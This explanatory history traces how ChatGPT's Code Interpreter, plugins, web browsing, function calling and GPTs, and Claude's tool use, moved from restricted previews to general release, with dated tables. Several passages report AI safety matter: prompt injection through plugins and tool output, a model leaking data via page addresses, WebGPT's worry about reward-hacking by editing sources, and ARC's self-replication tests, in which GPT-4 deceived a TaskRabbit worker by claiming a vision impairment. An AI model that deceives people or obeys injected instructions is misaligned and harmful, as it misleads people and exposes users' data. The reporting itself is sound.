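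OpenAI was short of computing power at the time. In late May Sam Altman met about 20 developers in London and reportedly told them that a shortage of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, was delaying the company's plans. Kahn (2023), in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout about a huge chips shortage*, reported this from a blog post by one of the people present. The delays Kahn lists concern longer inputs and image input for GPT-4, not Code Interpreter, whose Python programs run mostly on ordinary processors. This is a guess, but the shortage could have affected Code Interpreter indirectly, because a model that writes a program, reads an error message and tries again uses more GPU time than one that answers at once.

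Competition may explain why plugins opened when they did. VentureBeat called the timing "highly convenient" because Google had announced large upgrades to its own chatbot, Bard, only days before. Those upgrades could have prompted OpenAI to release whatever was nearest to ready, but they don't explain why Code Interpreter stayed restricted.

### When did Code Interpreter stop being a beta?

The date when OpenAI removed the beta label is harder to find than the access date, because the company didn't announce the change. The first sign of it came on 28 August 2023, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for businesses. Enterprise customers got unlimited use of Code Interpreter, which OpenAI now called Advanced Data Analysis. For some weeks, the tool was a standard feature for these customers but still in beta for individuals. A Time article written after the launch described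 it as a beta feature that Plus subscribers had to turn on in their settings.

On 17 October OpenAI recorded in its release notes that browsing had left beta, but the notes contain no such entry for Advanced Data Analysis. VentureBeat reported that later that month some subscribers saw a message in ChatGPT saying access to browsing, data analysis and image generation was "now automatic", though they could still choose a tool by hand. OpenAI made the change official on 6 November, when it told Plus subscribers in *Introducing GPTs* (2023) that they could use all three tools without switching between models.

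OpenAI did give user demand as a reason for this step, saying it had heard "your feedback about how the model picker is a pain". But not all users wanted the change. Willison (2023) ran a Twitter poll, reported in *Exploring GPTs*, in which 61% of those who had tried the combined mode found it "Annoying and not v. good", though his followers are not typical subscribers. His own main complaint was about web searches he had not asked for.

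The switch in the settings took longer to disappear. In the forum thread *Code Interpreter Availability*, a subscriber who asked about the tool in November seems to have found it in the settings after learning its new name. In *Unable to access Advanced Data Analysis*, subscribers worried that they had lost the tool, and others told them the switch was gone because the tool was now always on. In *ChatGPT Plus: no access to Code Interpreter/ Advanced Data Analysis*, a subscriber had only plugins left in the list of beta features by late February 2024, and another user explained that data analysis was "out of Beta".

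So the switch disappeared between November 2023 and late February 2024, probably not for everyone on the same day. The best date for the end of the beta is 6 November, 228 days after the announcement, because subscribers no longer needed the switch from that day. If the beta is instead counted as lasting until its label was removed, the wait could have been as long as 341 days. Neither date meets OpenAI's May 2023 definition of general availability, which required access for all ChatGPT users, because free users still did not have the tool.

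### The feature that never left beta

Plugins struggled almost as soon as they reached a wide audience. Kahn's source for the London meeting was Raza Habib, the head of Humanloop, which makes software for AI developers. According to Habib's post, Altman told the developers that OpenAI was still working out how Plus subscribers wanted to use plugins, that plugins lacked product-market fit (not enough people wanted them), and that they were unlikely to come to the API soon. In March, OpenAI had promised API customers that they would get plugins after the alpha.

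It is unclear whether the judgement about "product-market fit" was Altman's or Habib's. Kahn treats it as Habib's inference from Altman's remarks, while Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs* attributes the phrase to Altman. In a saved copy of Habib's *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, the phrase appears in quotation marks in a heading, which suggests that Altman used it, but the sentence below, which makes an exception for browsing, is a paraphrase. The original page can't resolve the question because it now contains only an introduction and a notice that the content "has been removed at the request of OpenAI". OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment.

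The verdict came early, whoever gave it. The meeting took place about ten days after the beta began, when the rollout to subscribers had barely finished, so most of the evidence must have come from the small alpha group. The verdict may still have been right. Willison wrote that it matched his own habits, and quoted the writer Matt Rickard's explanation that people who know what they want can often get it faster with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't know find it hard to steer a chatbot towards it.

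OpenAI kept plugins in beta for the rest of 2023 while it prepared a replacement. On 6 November it introduced GPTs, which could connect to outside services through actions. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI took plugins off ChatGPT's home screen the same day. OpenAI wrote that "the GPT marketplace will supersede the plugin store", according to a notice a developer quoted in the forum thread *Are plugins no longer available?*. It seems to have stopped accepting new plugins at about this time. A developer in another thread, *Will ChatGPT plugins be discontinued?*, had expected it to start accepting them again, "but there's been nothing".

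Just before Christmas 2023, OpenAI emailed plugin developers and invited them to turn their work into GPTs. When some of them took this as the end of plugins, Kilpatrick replied that "plugins aren't going away yet". Users could not start new conversations with plugins from 19 March 2024, and existing conversations ended on 9 April, according to the forum notice *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins - Closed March 19 2024*. By early April, one subscriber found that the list of beta features had disappeared from the settings. Another user explained in *In my Settings menu is no Beta features. Its 6.4.2024* (2024) that there were no beta features left to list.

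OpenAI said it had decided to end the plugin beta "based on the adoption of GPTs by both users and builders", according to a notice quoted by KnowTechie. It compared the little over 1,000 plugins in the plugin store with the hundreds of thousands of GPTs already in its new store.

That comparison is a lopsided measure of what people wanted. Any Plus subscriber could make a GPT in a few minutes without writing code, while a plugin needed a working API and its developer first needed an invitation from OpenAI. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes Sascha Reuter, a software founder, as saying that some developers were still waiting for invitations when GPTs replaced plugins. OpenAI had therefore limited the supply of plugins itself. The number of people who used each product would have been a better measure, but the notice did not include it.

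OpenAI also assured users that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins, but some users disagreed. Subscribers could enable up to three plugins from different companies in one conversation, and one forum user quoted by Techopedia regularly combined tools for reading PDFs, searching the web and drawing diagrams. He asked whether GPTs could do the same and got no answer from OpenAI. Another user replied that mixing plugins had been powerful but also "unpredictable and uncontrollable", though he said he did not know whether this was why OpenAI was dropping them.

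Safety could well have played a part. Rehberger's attack had depended on this kind of mixing, with one plugin reading the hostile page and another opening the mailbox. Gizmodo suggested that security was part of the reason for the change, citing researchers who had told Wired that plugins could expose a user's chat history and personal information. OpenAI had given safety as a reason for opening plugins slowly, but when it closed them it wrote only about adoption and the improvements users had asked for.

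Plugins count as an unfinished interval of 383 days. The name is now used for newer tools, for example in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business* (2026) release notes, but these are not the plugins of 2023. The underlying ability survived in GPTs. When Willison tried them in November 2023, he pasted in the API description he had written for an experimental plugin in March, and it worked unchanged.

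## How long did web browsing take to get from WebGPT to ChatGPT users?

OpenAI published WebGPT, a research prototype that could browse the web, on 16 December 2021. It opened a browsing alpha to the first ChatGPT users 462 days later, on 23 March 2023. Browsing left beta 208 days after that, although OpenAI had switched it off for 86 of those days, and free users got it in May 2024. The WebGPT paper proposed that developers should need more proof of safety before giving web access to more capable models.

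### A model that learned to look things up

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that could answer only from what it had learned in training and tended to invent facts about obscure topics. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described giving GPT-3 a text-only browser. At each step, the model received only a written summary of the question, the current page, its recent actions and the number of actions it had left, so it retained nothing from earlier steps that the summary left out. It replied with one command from a short list: search Bing, click a link, scroll, go back, find a phrase or quote a passage. After browsing, it wrote an answer based on the passages it had quoted.

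In the paper's illustration, someone asks how to train the local crows to bring gifts. The actions so far are searching, clicking on a birdwatching blog, quoting a passage about crows giving gifts to humans, and going back to the search results.

To teach GPT-3 to use these commands, people used the same browser to answer about 6,000 questions, most of them from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to copy these demonstrations. People also compared about 21,500 pairs of the model's answers. The researchers used most of these comparisons to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT answered each question 64 times and kept the answer that the second model ranked highest.

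This version had learned from human demonstrators. Human judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, with ties counted as half, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time.

WebGPT did less well on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch people who believe common misconceptions. Its answers were true 75% of the time and both true and informative 54% of the time, better than GPT-3 but worse than humans. It sometimes relied on unreliable websites. For example, when asked whether a person who dreams of something and makes a wish will succeed, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

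OpenAI called WebGPT a prototype in its summary of the research and did not offer it to customers. Running 64 attempts for every question would also have been expensive in a public service. In the paper, OpenAI warned that citations made the answers look more authoritative than they deserved. It suggested limiting access as one way to deal with the model's tendency to reinforce users' existing beliefs.

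### The 2021 argument for allowing web access

WebGPT used the live web both in training and when answering questions, and Nakano and colleagues explained why they thought this was safe enough. They first warned that a model that could fill in forms might edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. Even if no human had shown it how, a model trained by trial and error might do this by chance and learn to repeat it because it earned a better score.

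WebGPT could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links. Its browser had no command for filling in a form, so the model had no direct way to edit Wikipedia. The researchers accepted that a capable enough system might use these limited powers to gain greater ones, but they judged WebGPT to be far below that level and so called the risk "very low".

The WebGPT researchers did not expect this reasoning to hold for every later model. They wrote that more capable models could pose much more serious risks, and that as capabilities increase, "so should the burden of proof of safety" for giving models access to the web, even during training. They suggested tripwire tests as part of that proof. Such a test might give the model a chance to take a forbidden shortcut and raise an alarm if it did.

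OpenAI judged WebGPT's abilities fairly informally. Its summary based the judgement on "our experience with GPT-3" and gave no test result. The paper also did not specify how much proof a stronger model would need, or who should decide whether there was enough.

Critics soon objected that following a link is not always harmless, and OpenAI had acknowledged in its summary that doing so "can have side-effects". A browser normally opens a link by sending the website a GET request, which by convention only fetches a page, while submitting a form usually sends a POST request. But many websites don't follow the convention, and a plain link may log someone out, delete a file or ban a user from a forum. Such accidents are part of the reason browsers became more cautious about loading links in advance. WebGPT's limit was therefore less firm than "it can only read" suggests. The danger was probably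 small, though, since most destructive links work only for someone who is logged in, and the model had no command for typing a password.

Some AI safety researchers also thought it reckless to train a model by rewarding it for getting results on the live internet, where its actions could have permanent effects. WebGPT's best version partly avoided this problem because it learned by copying people, although the team also trained versions by trial and error. Others replied that a model clever enough to do serious damage with a browser could probably do it without one. They thought keeping weak models offline made them much less useful and only slightly safer, and that developers could learn from these models' mistakes without much harm. But if restricting the browser offers little protection, testing the model itself becomes more important.

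### From the prototype to the end of the beta

| Date | Step | Days since previous step | Days since WebGPT | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2021 | WebGPT published | – | 0 | Research into more truthful answers |
| 23 March 2023 | Alpha in ChatGPT | 462 | 462 | Gradual start to study use and safety |
| 12 May 2023 | Beta for Plus subscribers | 50 | 512 | None |
| 3 July 2023 | Withdrawn | 52 | 564 | It could show a page's full text |
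| 27 September 2023 | Relaunched for Plus and Enterprise | 86 | 650 | Feedback and controls for websites |
| 17 October 2023 | End of beta | 20 | 670 | None |
| 13 May 2024 | Rollout to free users begins | 209 | 879 | Mission to make AI widely available |
| 25 July 2024 | SearchGPT prototype | 73 | 952 | To get feedback |
| 31 October 2024 | ChatGPT search for paying users | 98 | 1,050 | Easier answers; prototype feedback |
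| 16 December 2024 | Search for all logged-in users | 46 | 1,096 | Feedback and product improvements |
| 5 February 2025 | Search without an account | 51 | 1,147 | None |

During the first 462 days, from WebGPT to the browsing alpha, OpenAI had not announced a browsing product for customers to wait for, so that period wasn't a restricted preview. ChatGPT didn't exist for most of that time. OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022 and the browsing alpha 113 days later. By then, OpenAI's partner Microsoft had been running Bing Chat, which connected an OpenAI model to the web, for 44 days.

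The March 2023 alpha kept most of WebGPT's restrictions. OpenAI cited WebGPT as part of the motivation for the feature, and again used a text-based browser and Bing. The browser could send only GET requests, which OpenAI said reduced "but does not eliminate" some kinds of risk, as critics had argued in 2021. OpenAI ruled out actions such as submitting forms because they would create more opportunities for security and safety problems, and it kept that ban well beyond the beta. It also ran the browser separately from its other systems, limited how fast it could send requests to websites, and relied on Bing's filters to keep out unreliable or harmful pages.

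ChatGPT Plus subscribers got browsing in the same May beta as third-party plugins. On 24 May OpenAI connected the feature more closely to Bing and began calling it "Browse with Bing". On 22 June it added browsing to the mobile app, where subscribers used it with GPT-4. OpenAI switched the feature off on 3 July.

From alpha to the end of beta, browsing took 208 days, or 122 if the time offline is left out.

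### Why browsing disappeared for 86 days

Users could sometimes reproduce the fault just by asking ChatGPT for the full text at a web address. OpenAI said it was disabling browsing while it fixed the problem because it wanted to "do right by content owners", according to a tweet quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw*.

Publishers' main worry was paywalls. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* cites a report that several users had read subscriber-only articles by telling ChatGPT to print them. OpenAI did not explain how the tool got past the paywalls. One likely explanation is that some news sites send the whole article to the reader's browser and then hide it with a program on the page. A text-based browser that doesn't run the program displays the full text.

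Microsoft may have noticed the problem first. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the head of Bing had tweeted about a week earlier that Bing Chat had a mechanism to keep paywalled text out of its answers if the publisher had marked the page as paywalled. He said he would tell OpenAI to "double-check this". It isn't clear whether he did, or whether OpenAI already knew.

This was a content problem rather than a safety problem. Publishers lost control of articles they charge for, but nothing in OpenAI's explanation suggests that the model took a dangerous action or followed instructions from a hostile page. In a second tweet, OpenAI thanked subscribers for testing and added "This is why we started with a beta". The beta did reveal the fault, but only after OpenAI had opened the feature to every subscriber. The alpha group could reasonably have found it earlier, since asking for the text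 of a page is one of the most obvious uses of a browser.

When browsing returned on 27 September, OpenAI announced it on social media and in its release notes, but did not publish a blog post (Lazzaro, 2023, *ChatGPT plugs into the internet's real-time data firehose*). OpenAI said it had received useful feedback since May. ChatGPT would now follow robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors should avoid. It would also identify itself to websites so that they could control how it used them (Search Engine Roundtable, 2023, *ChatGPT Relaunches Browse With Bing Respecting Robots.txt Protocols*).

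Neither update was new. OpenAI had said in its March launch post that the browser obeyed robots.txt and identified itself as "ChatGPT-User", and Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Bot* (2023) had explained that month how website owners could block it. OpenAI didn't say why it presented these controls as updates. The closer connection to Bing in May may have broken them, they may never have worked properly, or OpenAI may have just described old features as improvements.

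The updates also don't match the fault very well. A website can use robots.txt to block ChatGPT from a page, but not to let it summarise the page without printing it in full. OpenAI may have fixed the printing separately, though its relaunch announcement didn't mention it. Publishers clearly had a way to opt out, and some used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI lets ChatGPT loose on the internet again* found that ChatGPT could no longer read the latest news from the New York Times.

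The change OpenAI made for the relaunch gave websites more control, but it was not evidence that browsing was safe. Twenty days later, OpenAI took the feature out of beta, so Plus and Enterprise customers no longer had to switch it on in their settings. OpenAI gave no reason for the timing.

### Free users, and a second start with search

At the relaunch, OpenAI promised to expand browsing to all users "soon", according to ARY News' *ChatGPT users can now browse internet, OpenAI says* (2023). The expansion began 229 days later, on 13 May 2024, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a faster model. Free users began to get several tools previously limited to paying customers, including answers from the web, data analysis (formerly Code Interpreter), file uploads, GPTs and the GPT Store. The tools were due to arrive "over the coming weeks", so some people got them later than the date in the table.

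That was 417 days after OpenAI announced browsing and Code Interpreter. Under the definition OpenAI used in May 2023, neither feature could count as generally available before then. Even then, free users had a limited number of GPT-4o messages and were switched to GPT-3.5 when they ran out.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* attributed the wider release to the company's mission, which it said included making advanced tools "available to as many people as possible". The mission had been the same a year earlier, so it doesn't explain why free users got the tools in May 2024. Cost may be a better explanation, though OpenAI did not give it as a reason. A faster model may have been cheaper to run, and OpenAI said the message limit would depend on "usage and demand", which suggests that computing capacity still mattered.

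Ten weeks later OpenAI began again with SearchGPT, a separate, temporary search prototype that answered questions with up-to-date information and prominent links to its sources. *SearchGPT Prototype* (OpenAI, 2024) described the testers as a small group of users and publishers, and *OpenAI's new SearchGPT takes aim at Google* (Goldman, 2024) put the number of users at 10,000. OpenAI said it wanted feedback and planned to move the best parts into ChatGPT. Unlike with plugins, it did not present the small start as a way to study safety.

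Publishers were much more involved in this launch than in the browsing alpha. OpenAI had worked with several of them on the design, and it gave websites a way to manage how they appeared in the results. A site could refuse to let OpenAI train models on its pages and still appear in search. OpenAI now says that if a site blocks its search bot, ChatGPT will leave the site out of search answers but may still link to it. These controls give publishers a finer choice than they had at the time of the July 2023 withdrawal, which was over much the same issue.

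On 31 October 2024, 98 days after the prototype, OpenAI added search to ChatGPT for Plus and Team subscribers and people on the SearchGPT waitlist. *Introducing ChatGPT search* (2024) said that the company had used feedback from the prototype, and listed the many news organisations it had consulted. OpenAI planned to add business and education customers within weeks and free users within months.

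Free users with an account got search on 16 December. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said the company had listened to feedback and that search was now faster, worked better on mobile phones and had new maps, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT search expands to free users globally as OpenAI enhances capabilities*. An AFP report in Fortune, *OpenAI opens ChatGPT internet search to all users* (2024), described the release mainly as a challenge to Google. Both could be true, since a company competing with Google needs search that is fast and free.

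On 5 February 2025, OpenAI removed the last restriction on who could use search when it stopped requiring an account. It had let people use ChatGPT itself without signing up since April 2024, so for ten months people without an account could chat but not use the new search. OpenAI recorded the change in a two-sentence note at the top of its October post and gave no reason.

Search reached free users 144 days after the prototype opened, about a third of the time browsing had taken. By then, OpenAI had run a browsing tool for paying customers for more than a year, and many of the technical and legal questions were no longer new. The comparison slightly overstates how much faster search was, because free users could already get some answers from the web when the prototype opened.

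### Did the proof rise with the models?

Nakano and colleagues tied the burden of proof to a model's capabilities, not to its number of users. On a strict reading, OpenAI needed no new proof to end the beta in October 2023 or to let people search without an account, because neither step depended on a stronger model. But it did give web access to models stronger than the GPT-3 of 2021: first GPT-4, then GPT-4o, and then the model behind ChatGPT search.

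OpenAI came closest to supplying that proof with GPT-4. Its safety report, the *GPT-4 System Card*, came out with the model on 14 March 2023, nine days before the browsing alpha. It describes tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, of whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The WebGPT researchers had worried about something similar, a model that turns limited access into greater power. ARC let the model run programs and delegate work to copies of itself, and set it tasks such as tricking a particular person into giving up information and hiding its tracks on a server.

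ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources, although the model managed some smaller steps. In one exercise, it needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. It contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the solution.

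ARC's tests provided more evidence than OpenAI had offered for WebGPT, where it argued from experience with GPT-3. But ARC did not have the final version of GPT-4, which had a longer memory for text and solved problems better. OpenAI said both improvements were relevant to the abilities being tested. ARC also could not train the model for the tasks. According to the system card, ARC would need to test the final version and train it for the tasks "before a reliable judgement" was possible. OpenAI did not report such a follow-up when it opened browsing to the alpha group or, seven weeks later, to all subscribers.

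Other parts of the system card give reasons for more caution about web access. OpenAI wrote that people trying to build weapons might benefit from combining GPT-4 with internet browsing, and that the model could help to identify private individuals if it had outside data. One tester gave GPT-4 a web search and several chemistry tools and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI noted that the same method could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. The card also reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content, but figures like this measure only what the model writes and don't cover what it does with a browser.

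OpenAI's red-teaming of plugins came closer to testing web access itself, but the company published no success rates from it and no results from any tripwire test of browsing. The WebGPT paper's discussion of live web access was about what a model might do to websites. By 2023, a more immediate danger was that a hostile website could manipulate the model. Proving a browsing tool safe would have required addressing both risks.

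OpenAI began giving free users GPT-4o and its web answers in the middle of outside testing. The *GPT-4o System Card*, which OpenAI published after the testing had ended, says that more than 100 outside testers worked on the model from early March to late June 2024. Some of the later testing may have concerned voice features that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI could also have argued that a model it described as having "GPT-4-level intelligence" needed little extra evidence, particularly as subscribers had been browsing with GPT-4 for months, but it didn't make this argument in its launch post.

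ChatGPT search used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained further, partly on material derived from o1-preview, a model built for longer reasoning. The launch post describes this training in one sentence. Neither that post nor the two later notes about wider access give safety results for the new model. OpenAI may have run tests that it did not publish, but its public announcements gave the most safety evidence when only a small group could browse, and almost none as browsing and search reached everyone else.

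## Did function calling and GPTs go through a restricted preview?

Function calling had no restricted preview of its own. OpenAI opened it to API developers on 13 June 2023, the day it was announced. GPTs had a very short preview, mostly because of heavy traffic. All Plus subscribers could build them within nine days of the announcement on 6 November 2023, although the store for sharing them opened 65 days after the announcement. Anthropic's version of function calling took 191 days to go from a few partners to general availability.

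### How a model calls a function

Function calling gave developers who build their own products on OpenAI's models much the same ability that plugins gave ChatGPT. One of the examples in OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) is a user who writes "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday". An assistant could handle that request in four steps:

1. The developer's program sends the model the user's message and a description of a function, `send_email`. The description explains what the function does and what it needs, which is a recipient (`to`) and a text (`body`).
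2. The model decides whether the message calls for this function. If so, it replies with a structured request that names `send_email` and fills in Anya's address and a line about coffee.
3. The program reads the request and decides what to do. It can send the email, show the user a draft first, or refuse, for example because the address isn't in the user's contacts.
4. The program reports the result to the model, which tells the user that the invitation has gone out.

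The model can't send anything itself. Willison (2023) wrote on the day of the release that "Your code executes the function". The request is in JSON, a standard format that programs can read easily. OpenAI had trained new versions of GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo to detect when a message called for a function and to fill in the request as the developer had specified.

### Zero days, 23 or 82?

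Developers could use function calling with GPT-3.5 Turbo straight away, but OpenAI had kept a waitlist for GPT-4 API access since March. In the June announcement, OpenAI said only that it would invite "many more people" over the coming weeks and that it intended to remove the waitlist.

OpenAI made the GPT-4 API generally available on 6 July 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches its GPT-4 API into general availability* (2023). From that day, any API developer with a history of successful payments could use GPT-4. OpenAI said in *GPT-4 API general availability* that it planned to admit new developers by the end of the month and then raise rate limits, "depending on compute availability". It declared the GPT-3.5 Turbo API generally available on the same day. So for its first 23 days, function calling was open to developers only through APIs that OpenAI had not yet declared generally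 available.

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Release of function calling, 13 June 2023 | Use with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the same day | 0 |
| Release of function calling, 13 June 2023 | Use with GPT-4 for established paying developers, 6 July 2023 | 23 |
| Plugin alpha, 23 March 2023 | Release of function calling, 13 June 2023 | 82 |

There is a decent case for counting the 82 days from the plugin alpha to the release of function calling. OpenAI said that what it knew about using tools safely came from the plugin alpha. Plugins and function calling work in nearly the same way, and the function calling announcement lists chatbots that call outside tools "like ChatGPT Plugins" as something developers could now build. Function calling also gave API customers most of what they would have gained from the plugins OpenAI had promised them.

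But the alpha was a trial of something narrower than function calling. Its testers used a small number of plugins inside ChatGPT, which OpenAI controlled. Function calling let developers connect the models to any program they wrote, in products that OpenAI did not run. OpenAI could learn from the alpha how its models handled tools, but not what a large number of developers would do with tools of their own.

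The restricted preview of function calling is better counted as zero days, because no developer had to wait for the feature once it existed. The 82 days are how long OpenAI had been able to watch a similar feature, plugins, in use, including 32 days when plugins were open to all Plus subscribers.

### A release with a known flaw

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that since the plugin alpha it had "learned much about making tools and language models work together safely", but didn't say what it had learned. It admitted that there were "still open research questions" and gave as an example a proof-of-concept prompt injection through a tool's output. This fits the attack on plugins that Rehberger had demonstrated in May. OpenAI said it was working to reduce this and other risks.

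In the meantime, it advised developers to use information only from tools they trusted and to ask the user to confirm any action with real-world effects, such as sending an email, posting online or buying something.

The first piece of advice is hard to follow in the products where it matters most. A developer may have good reason to trust the program that fetches a user's email, but strangers write the emails. Web search has the same problem.

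Asking for confirmation is more useful. If a hidden instruction made the model address the email to an attacker instead of Anya, the user could notice the wrong address before the program sent the email. This works only if people read what they approve, and it helps less with functions that seem harmless. For example, a model that can only open web pages can still leak private information by putting it into the address of a page on an attacker's website, and few developers would ask users to approve every page.

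OpenAI offered both points as advice, not as conditions for using the feature. It also reported no test of how often the new models obeyed hostile text. In a note added to the announcement on 20 July, it said it looked at many measures before releasing a model and the new GPT-4 was significantly better at calling functions. It listed instruction following, factual accuracy and refusals as areas it was trying to improve, but not resistance to prompt injection. The statement about having "learned much" is therefore a safety assurance, although OpenAI immediately followed it with an example of what can still go wrong, which is unusual for a company.

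### Did the plugin safeguards carry over?

Within two weeks, critics concerned with AI safety argued that OpenAI had dropped the protections it used for plugins. Plugin developers had needed an invitation, and users had chosen which plugins to switch on. With function calling, developers could connect any tools they liked with no oversight of whether they used them safely, and could let the model take one action after another with no person involved. The critics cited Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, who had called for a ban on powerful autonomous systems that act in the world unless proven safe.

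They also feared that a sudden change could go wrong as it had with Bing Chat, because on 27 June OpenAI would automatically move applications that used the standard model names to the new versions. This was the weakest part of their argument, since the new models could call a function only if the developer's program described one. The switch therefore did not add functions to applications that had none.

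The best defence of OpenAI is that developers could already do most of this. Willison described function calling as an implementation of ReAct, an existing method in which a model alternates between written reasoning and requests for actions, which the developer's program carries out. A developer could get this from an ordinary model by asking it to write its requests in a fixed form and then searching its text for them. If OpenAI had held function calling back, developers would have kept using this less reliable method. That isn't obviously safer, since an assistant could garble its requests to send email.

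Some uses also involve no action. The day after the release, Willison (2023) pointed to code by Kyle McDonald that used the feature to extract data from the Los Angeles police department's news articles. McDonald described a function only to get the data back in a fixed format, and his program ignored the function call itself.

In July, OpenAI argued that the structured format of its chat API, which includes function calling, "helps lower the risk of prompt injection attacks" because developers can keep users' text separate from the instructions. It gave no figures for the reduction. Three weeks earlier, it had warned that text from a tool could still steer the model.

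The critics accepted the main defence's point that GPT-4 could use tools before June, but said it often failed, for instance by inventing tools it did not have. They argued that training it to call functions properly would make programs that act on their own much more practical, and that more people would build them. That seems right, and it makes the lack of oversight more important. The defence shows that function calling was a smaller jump in ability than the critics feared, but it doesn't make up for the absence of the invitations OpenAI had used to limit who could build plugins.

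### Claude's slower route

Anthropic announced its version, tool use, five months after OpenAI's.

| Date | Who could use it | Days since first beta | Reason Anthropic gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2023 | A few partners | 0 | "By popular demand" |
| 4 April 2024 | Any API developer, in a public beta | 135 | None, though it asked for feedback |
| 30 May 2024 | General availability | 191 | New features and customers' results |

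In *Introducing Claude 2.1* (2023), Anthropic called tool use a beta "in early development" and said it was still building features for developers and writing guidance on prompts. Anthropic did not say who could try the beta. According to Willison (2023), only "a very limited set of partners" had access, so it was closer to what Microsoft calls a private preview.

The public beta's start date comes from its name, which ends in 2024-04-04. The Decoder's *Anthropic makes its Claude 3 family more versatile through tool use* (2024) covered it the next day. Anthropic's documentation for the beta, *Tool use (function calling)*, called the feature "production-ready" but listed several limits. Claude could not yet stream its replies (send them piece by piece while still writing), tools could return only text, and the feature was not yet available through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

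Anthropic lifted all three limits in time for general availability, which its release notes date to 30 May. Anthropic's *Claude can now use tools* reported that developers could also make Claude use a particular tool. It quoted satisfied customers, including the education company StudyFetch, which had seen a 42% increase in positive feedback since adopting tool use. VentureBeat's *Anthropic Claude AI now autonomously interacts with external data and tools* quoted Anthropic's pitch that tool use "unlocks new capabilities for enterprises".

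These reasons concern demand and product quality. In the April documentation, Anthropic wrote that its Claude 3 models stayed more than 90% accurate with hundreds of simple tools to choose from, but this measures whether Claude can use tools correctly, not whether a hostile web page can misdirect it. The documentation's list of best practices covers topics such as how many tools to offer and how to handle errors. Anthropic did not mention prompt injection or advise developers to ask users for confirmation, either in that list or in the May announcement. OpenAI had been more open with developers about this a year earlier, even though it released its feature much faster.

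Anthropic's own statements suggest that the 191-day wait was due to unfinished software, so it shouldn't be treated as extra time for safety testing, though Anthropic may have used some of it that way. The company also switched from Claude 2.1 to the Claude 3 family during that time. If the April version counts as a new feature rather than a continuation of the old one, general availability came only 56 days later, and anyone with API access could use the feature in the meantime.

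### GPTs reach subscribers within days

Actions, the part of GPTs that replaced plugins, let people without a product of their own connect a model to outside services, for example to read an inbox or place an order. OpenAI said the design of actions drew on the plugin beta. It also built in a way for users to choose whether to send data to an outside company's API when a GPT used one. In June, it had only recommended such a check to developers.

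OpenAI announced GPTs at its DevDay conference on 6 November 2023. Plus and Enterprise customers could try a few examples that day. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, these customers would be able to create their own GPTs "this week". OpenAI does not call GPTs an alpha or a beta in the notes.

Conference attendees and some other selected users got access to custom GPTs first, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO says custom GPTs delayed due to heavier than expected usage* reported on 8 November. That day Altman said the release to all subscribers was late because people were using the new tools more than OpenAI had expected, and he warned of "service instability". VentureBeat gives the original release date as Monday 13 November, but OpenAI had promised access in the week of the conference, so Altman may have meant Monday 6 November.

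Some of the traffic may have come from an attack rather than from customers. Late that evening, Kilpatrick wrote that OpenAI was seeing a pattern that looked like a DDoS attack, in which someone floods a service with requests to overload it.

Altman then announced that all Plus subscribers had GPTs, as Search Engine Journal's *Custom GPTs Now Available For All ChatGPT Plus, Enterprise Subscribers* reported. He did so at some point between 8 November, when he was still apologising for the delay, and 15 November, when Willison wrote that Plus users could now create GPTs. The restricted stage lasted between two and nine days. OpenAI attributed the delay to traffic and did not say it was waiting for the first users to test anything.

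### The subscription pause and the late store

| Date | Event | Days since announcement | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November 2023 | GPTs announced | 0 | Users' requests |
| 8 November 2023 | Release to all subscribers late | 2 | Heavier use than expected |
| 14 November 2023 | New Plus subscriptions paused | 8 | Not enough capacity |
| 1 December 2023 | News that the store will slip to 2024 | 25 | "Unexpected things"; improvements to GPTs |
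| 13 December 2023 | Plus subscriptions reopened | 37 | More GPUs |
| 10 January 2024 | GPT Store opened to paying users | 65 | To help users find useful GPTs |

Soon after opening GPTs to all Plus subscribers, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers for 29 days. Altman said the surge in use since the conference "has exceeded our capacity", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses New Signups to Manage Overwhelming Demand* (2023). As Gizmodo pointed out, the pause limited the audience for GPTs because only paying customers could use them. Existing Plus subscribers kept their access.

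Altman reopened subscriptions on 13 December and thanked people for their patience "while we found more gpus". InfoKomputer's *Sempat dihentikan OpenAI kembali buka pendaftaran ChatGPT Plus* (2023) reproduces his post. The Decoder (2023) also attributed the pause to a shortage of GPUs. Unlike most delays in this history, this one has a stated cause that fits both its start and its end.

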